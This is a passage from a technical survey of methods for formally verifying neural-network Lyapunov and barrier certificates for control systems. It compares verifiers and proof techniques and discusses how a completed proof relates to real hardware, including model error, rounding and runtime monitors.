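Similarly, ab ≤ 1 + a − b. These are the McCormick bounds, named after a 1976 paper on optimisation. At the centre of the box, where a and b are both zero, the product is zero but both bounds equal 1, and no linear upper bound on this box is lower there. If a and b range only from −0.5 to 0.5, the error at the centre falls to 0.25.

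The Lie derivative contains one such product for each state variable, and the gradient of a deep network is itself built from products, so the errors add up. According to Li and colleagues, these products are why even the strongest verifier works poorly in higher dimensions.

They improved the bounds on the slopes. The slope of tanh is 1 − tanh²(y), a bell-shaped curve. α,β-CROWN could already bound it by combining its rules for tanh and for squares, but the resulting bounds were too loose. The new rules bound the curve directly. Near its peak the curve is concave, so a chord lies below it and a tangent above. In the tails it is convex, so a chord lies above it and a tangent below.

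### dReal against α,β-CROWN

Li and colleagues compared the two verifiers on the Lyapunov functions they had trained. The last column shows the strongest of their three tests that each system passed in all five training runs.

| System | State variables | dReal | α,β-CROWN | Strongest test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 39,265 s | 3.94 s | Formal proof |
| Double integrator | 2 | 359 s | 3.00 s | Formal proof |
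| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 1,480 s | 3.64 s | Formal proof |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 1,709 s | 3.94 s | Formal proof |
| Path tracking, large torque | 2 | 114 s | 3.77 s | Formal proof |
| Path tracking, small torque | 2 | 142 s | 3.67 s | Formal proof |
| Cartpole | 4 | No result | 76,443 s | Formal proof |
| Drone in a vertical plane | 6 | – | 209,504 s (invariance only) | PGD search |
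| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | – | – | PGD search |
| Ducted fan | 6 | – | – | PGD search |
| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | – | – | Simulated trajectories |

Li and colleagues state that their verifier is 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, but the two path-tracking times give ratios of only 30 and 39. α,β-CROWN took between three and four seconds on every system with two state variables, so the ratio mainly reflects how hard each problem was for dReal. Much of α,β-CROWN's time may be fixed overhead.

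Some of the gain may also come from a change in the procedure. The condition has to hold wherever V lies between two thresholds, c₁ and c₂, and nobody knows in advance how far apart the thresholds can be. The usual method is bisection, which repeats the whole verification for every new guess. Li and colleagues adjust the thresholds during a single run. When the program cannot prove the condition on a box, it searches the box for a counterexample. If it finds one, it moves the nearer threshold just past the value of V at that state. Boxes it has already proven remain proven, because the condition covers fewer states than before. The published times do not separate this saving from the effect of tighter bounds.

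The proof does not cover the states below c₁, but these states form a level set rather than an arbitrary ball, so trajectories that enter the set cannot leave it. In the systems with a full proof, the set fills less than 0.1% of the region of attraction.

Verification took seconds with two state variables but 21 hours for the cartpole, which has four. That was about ten times as long as training the cartpole. For the drone in a vertical plane, the verifier completed only a much weaker proof in 58 hours. It showed that V decreases where its value lies between 0.2 and 0.20001, and that no trajectory leaves through the edge of the domain. A trajectory that starts where V is at most 0.2 therefore stays in that region, but it need not converge. Even this thin shell took a long time to check, because it surrounds a six-dimensional set and extends in five directions.

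Shi and colleagues, by contrast, completed the full proof for a discrete-time model of the same kind of drone in 49 seconds, after training on cell bounds. Their condition contains no gradient, which probably explains part of the difference. But their V was a quadratic function rather than a network, and the certified region was far smaller. When Li and colleagues reran Shi's method, it produced a region with an average volume of 45, compared with 6.6 million for Li's method. The larger region, however, has passed only a PGD search.

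### Barrier functions with a free control input

Vertovec and colleagues apply linear bounds to control barrier functions. An ordinary barrier certificate describes a system with a fixed controller, whereas a control barrier function B requires that, at every state in the set it protects, some permitted control input u satisfies the barrier condition. A safety filter can then override any other controller when necessary.

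The method covers dynamics of the form x′ = f(x) + g(x)u, which are linear in the input u, so the best input is always at one end of its permitted range. If u can range from −10 to 10 and its coefficient in the barrier condition lies between 0.2 and 0.5 over a region, the input can contribute at least 2 everywhere in that region. The verifier adds this minimum contribution to linear bounds on B and on the product of B's gradient with f. It gets linear bounds on f from a first-order Taylor expansion with a proven limit on the remainder.

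The verifier divides the state space into simplices, which are triangles in two dimensions and tetrahedra in three. A linear function on a simplex takes its smallest value at a corner, so checking the corners is enough. If the lower bound on the condition is non-negative at every corner, the condition holds throughout the simplex. If the upper bound shows that some state in the protected set violates the condition, B is not a valid control barrier function. Otherwise, the verifier splits the simplex along its longest edge and repeats the checks on each part.

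On a desktop computer with a GTX 1060 graphics card, this method proved all six test cases. For two networks with two hidden layers of 64 tanh units, it took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds for dReal. dReal timed out on two others, including the largest network, which has hidden layers of 128, 256 and 128 units. The new method took 145 seconds on that network, whose 512 hidden units are well above the limit of 100 neurons that Dawson and colleagues reported in 2022.

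The number of units no longer predicts how long a proof takes. The verifier examined 9,142 regions for the network with 512 units, but it took 36 minutes and examined more than three million regions for one with 128 units. The number of state variables is a more likely cause of long proofs, since the test cases include a cartpole with four state variables. The verifier also has to split regions most finely where B or the barrier condition is close to zero.

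### Mixed-integer programming for discrete time

A mixed-integer program describes a ReLU network exactly, using one on/off variable a for each unit. For the unit with input y between −1 and 3, the output p has to satisfy

p ≥ 0, p ≥ y, p ≤ 3a, p ≤ y + 1 − a

If a = 1, these constraints force p = y, and if a = 0, they force p = 0. The solver begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear and easy to solve. Eliminating a from the last two constraints gives p ≤ 0.75y + 0.75, the same upper line as in bound propagation. The solver then branches on the variables that are not yet 0 or 1.

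*Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Clark and colleagues, 2023) uses this encoding to search for a state at which V fails to decrease by a fixed amount ζ in one step. The limits on the unit's input, −1 and 3 in the example, must be proven. Even a large guess can be too small, because multiplying a Lyapunov function by any positive constant gives another Lyapunov function, so the values inside the network can be arbitrarily large. If they exceed the guess, the program excludes states that may be violations. Wu and colleagues therefore compute the limits with interval bounds.

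The dynamics are usually not piecewise linear, so the solver cannot represent them exactly. Wu and colleagues divide the domain into boxes and enclose f between linear functions on each box. Between 0 and 1, for example, sin θ lies above the chord 0.84θ and below any of its tangents. The solver may then return a spurious counterexample, which satisfies the linear bounds but not the true dynamics. If the program finds by evaluation that a counterexample is spurious, it splits the box and tries again.

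Level sets are also harder to use in discrete time, because a trajectory can jump over the edge of a region, whereas a continuous one has to cross it. Wu and colleagues first bound how far the system can move in a single step. They then find the smallest value of V from the edge of the region out to that distance, and certify a level just below it. A state in that level set cannot jump out of the region, because it would have to land where V is higher.

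Their result is practical stability with a time bound. V falls by more than ζ at each step, so a trajectory starting at x₀ reaches the small box around the equilibrium within about V(x₀)/ζ steps.

The largest system they verified is the vertical take-off aircraft, which has six state variables. They say their method is the first automated one to produce a provably stable controller for this aircraft or the cartpole. But the certified regions can be tiny. When Li and colleagues ran the method on the cartpole, it succeeded in all five runs, but the average region had a volume of 0.021, compared with 306 for their own continuous-time method.

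### Enumerating the linear regions

In a network with a single hidden ReLU layer, each unit switches on or off at a hyperplane, which is a flat surface in the state space. These hyperplanes divide the space into regions where the network is linear. For a fixed number d of state variables, the maximum number of regions grows roughly in proportion to N^d, where N is the number of units. Doubling N therefore multiplies the maximum by about four when d is 2 and by about 64 when d is 6.

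Vaisi, Ferlez and Shoukry (2025), in *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions*, use these regions to find where a trained barrier function B is valid. A network trained on samples may have several disconnected sets of states where B ≤ 0, and some of these sets may extend into unsafe states. Rejecting the whole network would also discard the sets that are valid.

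Their algorithm first uses bound propagation to find a set of states where B satisfies the decrease condition. It then looks for an island entirely inside this set by moving between neighbouring linear regions, which differ in the activation state of a single unit. B is linear within each region, so the algorithm locates the island's edge without approximation.

As in the method of Wu and colleagues, a discrete trajectory can jump, here from one island to another. Vaisi and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant of the dynamics to bound how far a step can go, and require B to be positive at every state outside the island that is within that distance of it. The algorithm is sound but not complete, so it can fail to certify a valid island.

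It also needs the dynamics to be a ReLU network. If an engineer trains that network to imitate a physical system, the proof covers only the imitation. The enumeration of hyperplanes works only for networks with one hidden layer, because in deeper networks the boundaries between linear regions bend.

### Proofs from monotonicity

The certificates that Alavi and colleagues produced for systems with thousands of state variables use no bounds on the network at all. Both the systems and the networks for B are monotone, so raising a state variable never lowers the next state or the value of B. For a cell with lower corner p and upper corner q, they require:

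if B(p) ≤ δ, then B(f(q)) ≤ δ

If a state x in the cell has B(x) ≤ δ, then B(p) ≤ δ too, because p is the lower corner, so the requirement applies. Since f(x) is no higher than f(q) in any variable, B(f(x)) is also at most δ. Checking two corners is therefore enough to prove the condition for the whole cell. The training loss is computed only from such corners, so if it reaches zero, B is valid at every state. This is a rare case in which zero loss at finitely many points is a proof, without a Lipschitz constant or propagated bounds.

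A large cell can still fail the test even when every state in it satisfies the condition. Suppose each state is 0.9 times the previous one, B(x) = x and δ = 1. The cell from 0.8 to 1.6 fails because B(0.8) is below 1 and the upper corner moves to 1.44, even though no state with B(x) ≤ 1 ever rises above 1. If we split the cell at 1.1, the test succeeds because the lower part moves to at most 0.99 and the requirement does not apply to the upper part.

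Alavi and colleagues can also avoid splitting cells by looking several steps ahead. If B is at most δ for K steps in a row, they require it to be at most δ at the next step, and they check separately that the system is safe for the first K steps. In the example, five steps bring the upper corner down to 0.94, so the whole cell passes. For a traffic model with two state variables, the one-step condition failed on the original four cells and succeeded only after they were split into 103,000. For the traffic network with 1,000 variables, they used K = 50,000 and needed 151,001 samples and nine minutes. Their largest case, the oscillator network with 13,659 variables, needed only K = 2, 13,666 samples and 13 minutes.

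The Fossil 2.0 tool certified a population model with two state variables but did not finish within 12 hours when the model had three. Fossil does not use the system's monotonicity, so comparing it with a method that does is uneven.

The method needs only a simulator, not equations, but it assumes that the system is monotone without checking. Monotonicity has to be established from physics or from the structure of the model. Alavi and colleagues point out that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. But the embedding separates the influences that raise a variable from those that lower it, so it can lose cancellations between them, as interval arithmetic does.

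### How the methods compare

In the table below, "with a margin" means that a method can prove, with fine enough splitting, any condition that holds with a margin on a closed and bounded region. If the condition contains the gradient of V or B, that gradient must be continuous.

| Method | Activation functions | Dynamics | Complete | Size reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound propagation for Lyapunov functions | Tanh, sigmoid | Continuous time | With a margin | 4 state variables, or 6 for invariance alone |
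| Bound propagation for control barrier functions | Tanh, sigmoid, ReLU, leaky ReLU | Continuous time, linear in the control input | With a margin | 512 units; in another test, 4 state variables |
| Mixed-integer programming | ReLU | Discrete time, Lipschitz continuous | With a margin | 6 state variables |
| Region enumeration | ReLU, one hidden layer | Discrete time, given as a ReLU network | No | Limited by up to about N^d regions |
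| Monotonicity | Networks that are monotone by construction | Discrete time, monotone | No | 13,659 state variables |

System size alone does not show which method is better, because the proofs also differ in strength and in the region they cover. A mixed-integer proof for a system with six state variables may cover a tiny region, while the continuous-time proof for the cartpole covers a large one. For systems without special structure, the largest full proofs here have six state variables, although Shi and colleagues reached eight in discrete time with very small networks.

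## What a completed verification proves about the real system

A verifier that succeeds has proved an inequality about the formula it received. To conclude that a physical pendulum will stay upright, an engineer needs several further premises, which the verifier usually does not check:

- The origin is an equilibrium of the controlled system, and the formula contains the theorem's conditions in full strength.
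- Trajectories stay in the region where the conditions hold.
- The equations are close enough to the physical system.
- The program on board computes the controller that appears in the formula.

### The equilibrium and the exact conditions

Chang and colleagues assume f(0) = 0 in their theorem, but the formula they give to dReal contains only the conditions on V and its Lie derivative. Li and colleagues argue that two earlier continuous-time methods, that of Chang and colleagues and a 2024 method by Jiarui Wang and Mahyar Fazlyab, let the equilibrium shift, which makes their convergence guarantees unsound.

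The evidence in their appendix is narrower than this general claim, and for Chang and colleagues it concerns only the path-following code described earlier. If a vehicle is exactly on course on a circle of radius 1, moving at speed 1 with zero steering, its heading error starts to change at 1 radian per second. The project's public code repository has an open issue about the same fault.

Li and colleagues evaluated the other method's released controllers. One controls a double integrator, a mass that a force pushes along a line without friction. Li and colleagues limit the force to 1 on this task, and it should be zero when the mass rests at its target, but the controller's output there was 0.3733. For the Van der Pol oscillator, the output was −0.0633 instead of zero.

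A proof can still be useful when the equilibrium is shifted. For the system x′ = −x + 0.05 with V = x², the Lie derivative is −2x(x − 0.05), which is positive between 0 and 0.05 and negative outside that interval. A check that excludes a ball of radius 0.1 succeeds, although the system settles at 0.05 rather than 0. If the shift were 0.2, the check would fail at x = 0.2, because the Lie derivative is zero at any equilibrium.

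The same reasoning applies to the path-following task, where the excluded ball also has a radius of 0.1. If dReal received the dynamics with the faulty controller and still proved the conditions, any equilibrium in the checked region must lie inside that ball. The vehicle would then end up near its course. The criticism refutes convergence to the origin but not this weaker property, called practical stability.

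Controllers can satisfy the premise by construction. Li and colleagues use

u(x) = c · tanh(N(x) − N(x\*) + artanh(u\*/c))

where N is the network, c the limit on the input, x\* the equilibrium and u\* the input needed to stay there. At x\* the two network terms cancel and the output is exactly u\*, whatever the weights.

A separate problem is that dReal checked relaxed conditions for the ducted fan and the balancing robot. How much such a proof shows depends on how far the conditions were relaxed, and Chang and colleagues refer readers to a project website for the effect of this change. Suppose the relaxed condition lets V rise by up to 0.001 per second. A trajectory that starts at V = 0.5 then needs at least 500 seconds to leave the level set V ≤ 1. That may be long enough for an aircraft to land, but the relaxed condition does not prove that the trajectory converges.

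### Why the certified box is not a region of attraction

A negative Lie derivative throughout a box does not keep trajectories in the box. Consider

x′ = −x + 4y + 5·max(0, x − 1), y′ = −2y

on the square where x and y both lie between −1 and 1. The last term of the first equation is zero there. With V = x² + 4y², the Lie derivative on the square is −2x² + 8xy − 16y², which is negative everywhere except at the origin, so a verifier would accept V.

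A trajectory that starts at (0.9, 1), near the top right corner, moves right at a speed of 3.1 and crosses the edge x = 1 at a height of about 0.93. V falls all the way to the edge, from 4.81 to about 4.49. Outside the square, the extra term makes x grow without limit.

The level set V ≤ 1 is an ellipse that touches the left and right edges of the square and reaches halfway to the top and bottom. No trajectory can leave it. The certificate covers only this ellipse, which fills 39% of the square, and the starting point mentioned above is far outside it.

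Li and colleagues use a second condition that allows the level set to run past the edge. Wherever the set meets the edge of the domain, the motion has to point inwards:

f(x)·n(x) < 0

where n is the direction pointing straight out of the domain. On the right edge of the square, f·n = −1 + 4y, which is negative when y is below 0.25. V equals 1.25 at that height, so any level below 1.25 works, and the certified part of the square grows to about 47%.

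A plot cannot prove that a level set fits inside the domain, because that is a condition on every state on the domain's edge. Chang and colleagues report that dReal accepted a sum-of-squares Lyapunov function for the pendulum, yet their simulations show trajectories leaving the region drawn for it. If the conditions had held for the simulated system throughout a closed level set, no trajectory could have left that set. So either the plotted region extends beyond the states where the conditions held, or the simulated system differed from the one dReal checked.

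A valid level set guarantees safety only if every state in it is safe. For example, a drone's path to its hovering point may run into a wall. The level set has to exclude the wall, or the engineer needs a barrier certificate as well.

### Absorbing model error in the inequality

Suppose the verifier checks V against a model φ, while the real system follows f. The real rate of change is

∇V·f = ∇V·φ + ∇V·(f − φ)

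If the magnitude of ∇V never exceeds M, and the model φ never differs from the real dynamics f by more than e, then ∇V·(f − φ) is at most M·e. Proving ∇V·φ < −β with β ≥ M·e therefore proves ∇V·f < 0 for the real system, even if we don't know f exactly.

Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees*, train one network to imitate the dynamics and a second to serve as V. They bound the model error e by going through the nearest sample. Between an unsampled pair of state and input and its nearest sample, at distance r, the real dynamics change by at most K_f·r and the model by at most K_φ·r, where K_f and K_φ are Lipschitz constants. At the sample itself, the two differ by at most a measured amount a. Together this gives

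e ≤ K_f·r + a + K_φ·r

Their published values satisfy the inequality, though only just:

| Quantity | Path following | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|
| K_f, real dynamics | 45 | 33.2 |
| K_φ, model | 108 | 634 |
| r, distance to the nearest sample | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| a, largest error at a sample | 0.007 | 0.005 |
| Resulting bound on e | 0.0223 | 0.0384 |
| M, bound on the gradient of V | 4.43 | 0.51 |
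| M·e | 0.0988 | 0.0196 |
| β, margin proved by dReal | 0.1 | 0.02 |

The doubtful entry is r. In the path-following task, the states fill a disc of radius 0.8 and the input runs from −5 to 5. Placing a sample within 0.0001 of every combination of state and input takes at least 4.8 trillion samples. Zhou and colleagues describe their test set only as much larger than the training set. However, the proof needs only the input that the finished controller chooses at each state, and covering those combinations takes at least 64 million samples. A simulator could supply that many, but the engineer would have to draw them again whenever the controller changes.

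The method also assumes that the engineer knows K_f for a system whose equations are unknown. In the path-following experiment, Zhou and colleagues calculate K_f from the true equations. For a real machine, the engineer would have to get it from physical knowledge, because the steepest change seen in the data can be far below the true value. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the measurements contain no noise, which they name as a limitation.

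No fixed margin can hold right up to the equilibrium, so the excluded ball has to grow with the model error. For the pendulum, the ball reaches a lean of either 23 or 36 degrees, because the paper is inconsistent about whether the published value of 0.4 is the ball's radius or the square of its radius. Zhou and colleagues assume that a quadratic Lyapunov function covers the states inside the ball.

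### One inequality for every model that fits the data

*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* allows for noise differently. It assumes x′ = A·Z(x, u), where Z is a known list of functions, and looks for a single V that decreases under every matrix A that fits the noisy data.

For a given state, let p measure how strongly the possible noise acts along the gradient of V, and let q measure how strongly the model's prediction at that state depends on the noisy measurements. The noise can then change the Lie derivative by at most p·q. The theorem uses a slightly larger quantity,

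½(αp² + q²/α)

where α is a positive number that training adjusts along with the weights. This quantity is never smaller than p·q, and it equals p·q when α = q/p. The verifier has to prove that the Lie derivative of the fitted model plus this quantity is negative.

Because the same α is used at every state, the condition is much stricter than necessary at some of them. With α = 0.25, a state with p = 0.4 and q = 0.1 has a penalty of 0.04, which equals the true worst case. Swapping p and q leaves the true worst case at 0.04 but raises the penalty to 0.32. No invalid certificate can pass this test, but the extra strictness can make a valid one fail.

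The test system was a pendulum with 50 measurements, each with an error of up to 0.01 in every component of x′. Training gave α = 0.2489, and dReal proved the stricter condition for angles up to 3.14 radians and angular velocities up to 2, outside a small ball. The noise bound in the theorem covers the total error over all samples, so it grows with the number of measurements. The paper reports that certificates become harder to find as measurements are added, but that they could still be found with up to 1,000.

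This approach needs far less data than covering the space with samples, because the list Z contains most of the information. But the only error it accounts for is noise in x′.

Both methods also assume, as the theorem does, that the controller responds continuously. A digital controller holds its output constant between updates. For x′ = u with u = −30x and V = x², the Lie derivative is −60x², so the system looks very stable. But if the controller updates only ten times a second, the state changes from x to x − 3x = −2x between updates, doubling in size each time, and the system diverges. With a hundred updates a second, the state is multiplied by 0.7 each time and the system converges. An engineer can account for this by verifying a discrete-time system whose dynamics include the hold between updates.

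### From real numbers to a program

The proofs treat a network as a function of real numbers, but a processor rounds after every operation, typically to 32 bits. The computed function can therefore lack properties that the mathematical function has. For example, the SoftSign activation x/(1 + |x|) never decreases over the real numbers, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives a case where it decreases in 32-bit arithmetic. The program returns 0.9375 at x = 15 and 0.93749994 at x of about 15.000003.

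Such cases are common. The study tests 57 basic properties of activation functions, such as being symmetric or never decreasing, on every possible 32-bit input, and 13 of them fail. The order of operations also matters, because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) can round differently. The same weights can therefore give different outputs on two machines.

In a stability proof, V can remain a function of real numbers because it never has to run on the robot, but the verifier has to round its bounds outwards, as dReal does. According to the floating-point study, earlier work found numerical discrepancies large enough to invalidate many proofs from neural network verifiers.

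The controller runs on the robot, so its rounding errors affect the motion. One remedy is to verify the program code directly. One study tested eight automated software verifiers on 912 C programs, ranging from single mathematical functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. The correct answer for each program was known in advance. On average, the tools returned a correct verdict on 11% of the programs, an incorrect one on 3%, and no verdict on the rest. Roughly one verdict in five was wrong, counting both false alarms and false proofs.

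The tools could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, and giving them explicit code for functions such as tanh made no visible difference. These are poor results for anyone who wants to certify a controller this way, although most of the tools improved a lot between 2023 and 2024, after an earlier version of the benchmark came out.

For small controllers, a simpler remedy is to use the margin β. A rounding error in the controller's output changes the dynamics slightly, so the engineer can count it as part of the model error e. When a 32-bit processor adds up 80 weighted terms whose absolute values total 10, the rounding error is at most about 0.00005. In the path-following task, the margin allows a model error of up to 0.0226, and the bound on e is already 0.0223. The remaining 0.0003 would cover this rounding error, but not a steering motor that is off by 0.001.

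### Checking the certificate while the system runs

An engineer can test the conditions at the states the system visits instead of proving them at every state in advance. A monitor reads the current state, evaluates the certificate and its Lie derivative there, and switches to a backup controller if a condition fails. For a network with two layers of 64 units, this takes a few thousand multiplications per reading, and that count barely depends on the number of state variables.

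A monitor that tests only the current state can miss violations between samples, just as the training loss can. For example, with the rippled candidate for x′ = −x and c = 0.05, the monitor might sample the state at x = 0.6 and next at x = 0.5. Both states satisfy the conditions, but V rises between them and the monitor does not detect it.

The remedy is to check every state that the system could reach before the next reading. At x = 0.6 the speed is at most 0.6, so the state stays between 0.54 and 0.6 for the next 0.1 seconds. A solver or bound propagation can test that whole interval, and it finds the violation at 0.575 before the state gets there. If the test shows that the conditions hold throughout the interval, a barrier certificate proves that the system stays safe until the next reading.

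These regions are tiny compared with the domain. With six state variables between −1 and 1, each changing by at most 1 per second, the states reachable within 0.01 seconds fill at most a trillionth of the domain. But a backup controller may need more than 0.01 seconds of warning. If it needs half a second, the region to check can fill a sixty-fourth of the domain, and the monitor has to finish the check while the system is moving. The computation needed to look further ahead therefore grows with the number of state variables in much the same way as the computation needed for a full proof.

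A monitor can also detect errors that no proof about a formula would reveal, by comparing measured values of V over time without using the model. If V rises where the proof requires it to fall, the model, the program or a sensor must be wrong. Measurement error limits how quickly the monitor can detect this. Suppose V should fall by at least 0.1 per second, its gradient is at most 4.43 and each reading of the state is off by up to 0.001. Measurement error alone can then make two readings of V differ by almost 0.009, so the monitor has to wait about 0.09 seconds before a fall of the required size is certain to show.

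The engineer gives up the guarantee before the system starts. A successful check covers one trajectory for a short time, whereas a full proof covers every trajectory from the level set for all time. (A statistical bound from test runs also applies before the start, but it holds only with a certain probability.) The monitor may also raise a false alarm, because a certificate can fail at a state from which the system would have converged anyway. Each alarm requires a backup controller that works from the current state. For a slow vehicle, braking may be enough. A drone in fast flight cannot stop immediately, so its backup controller needs its own certified region, and the monitor has to raise the alarm before the drone leaves that region.
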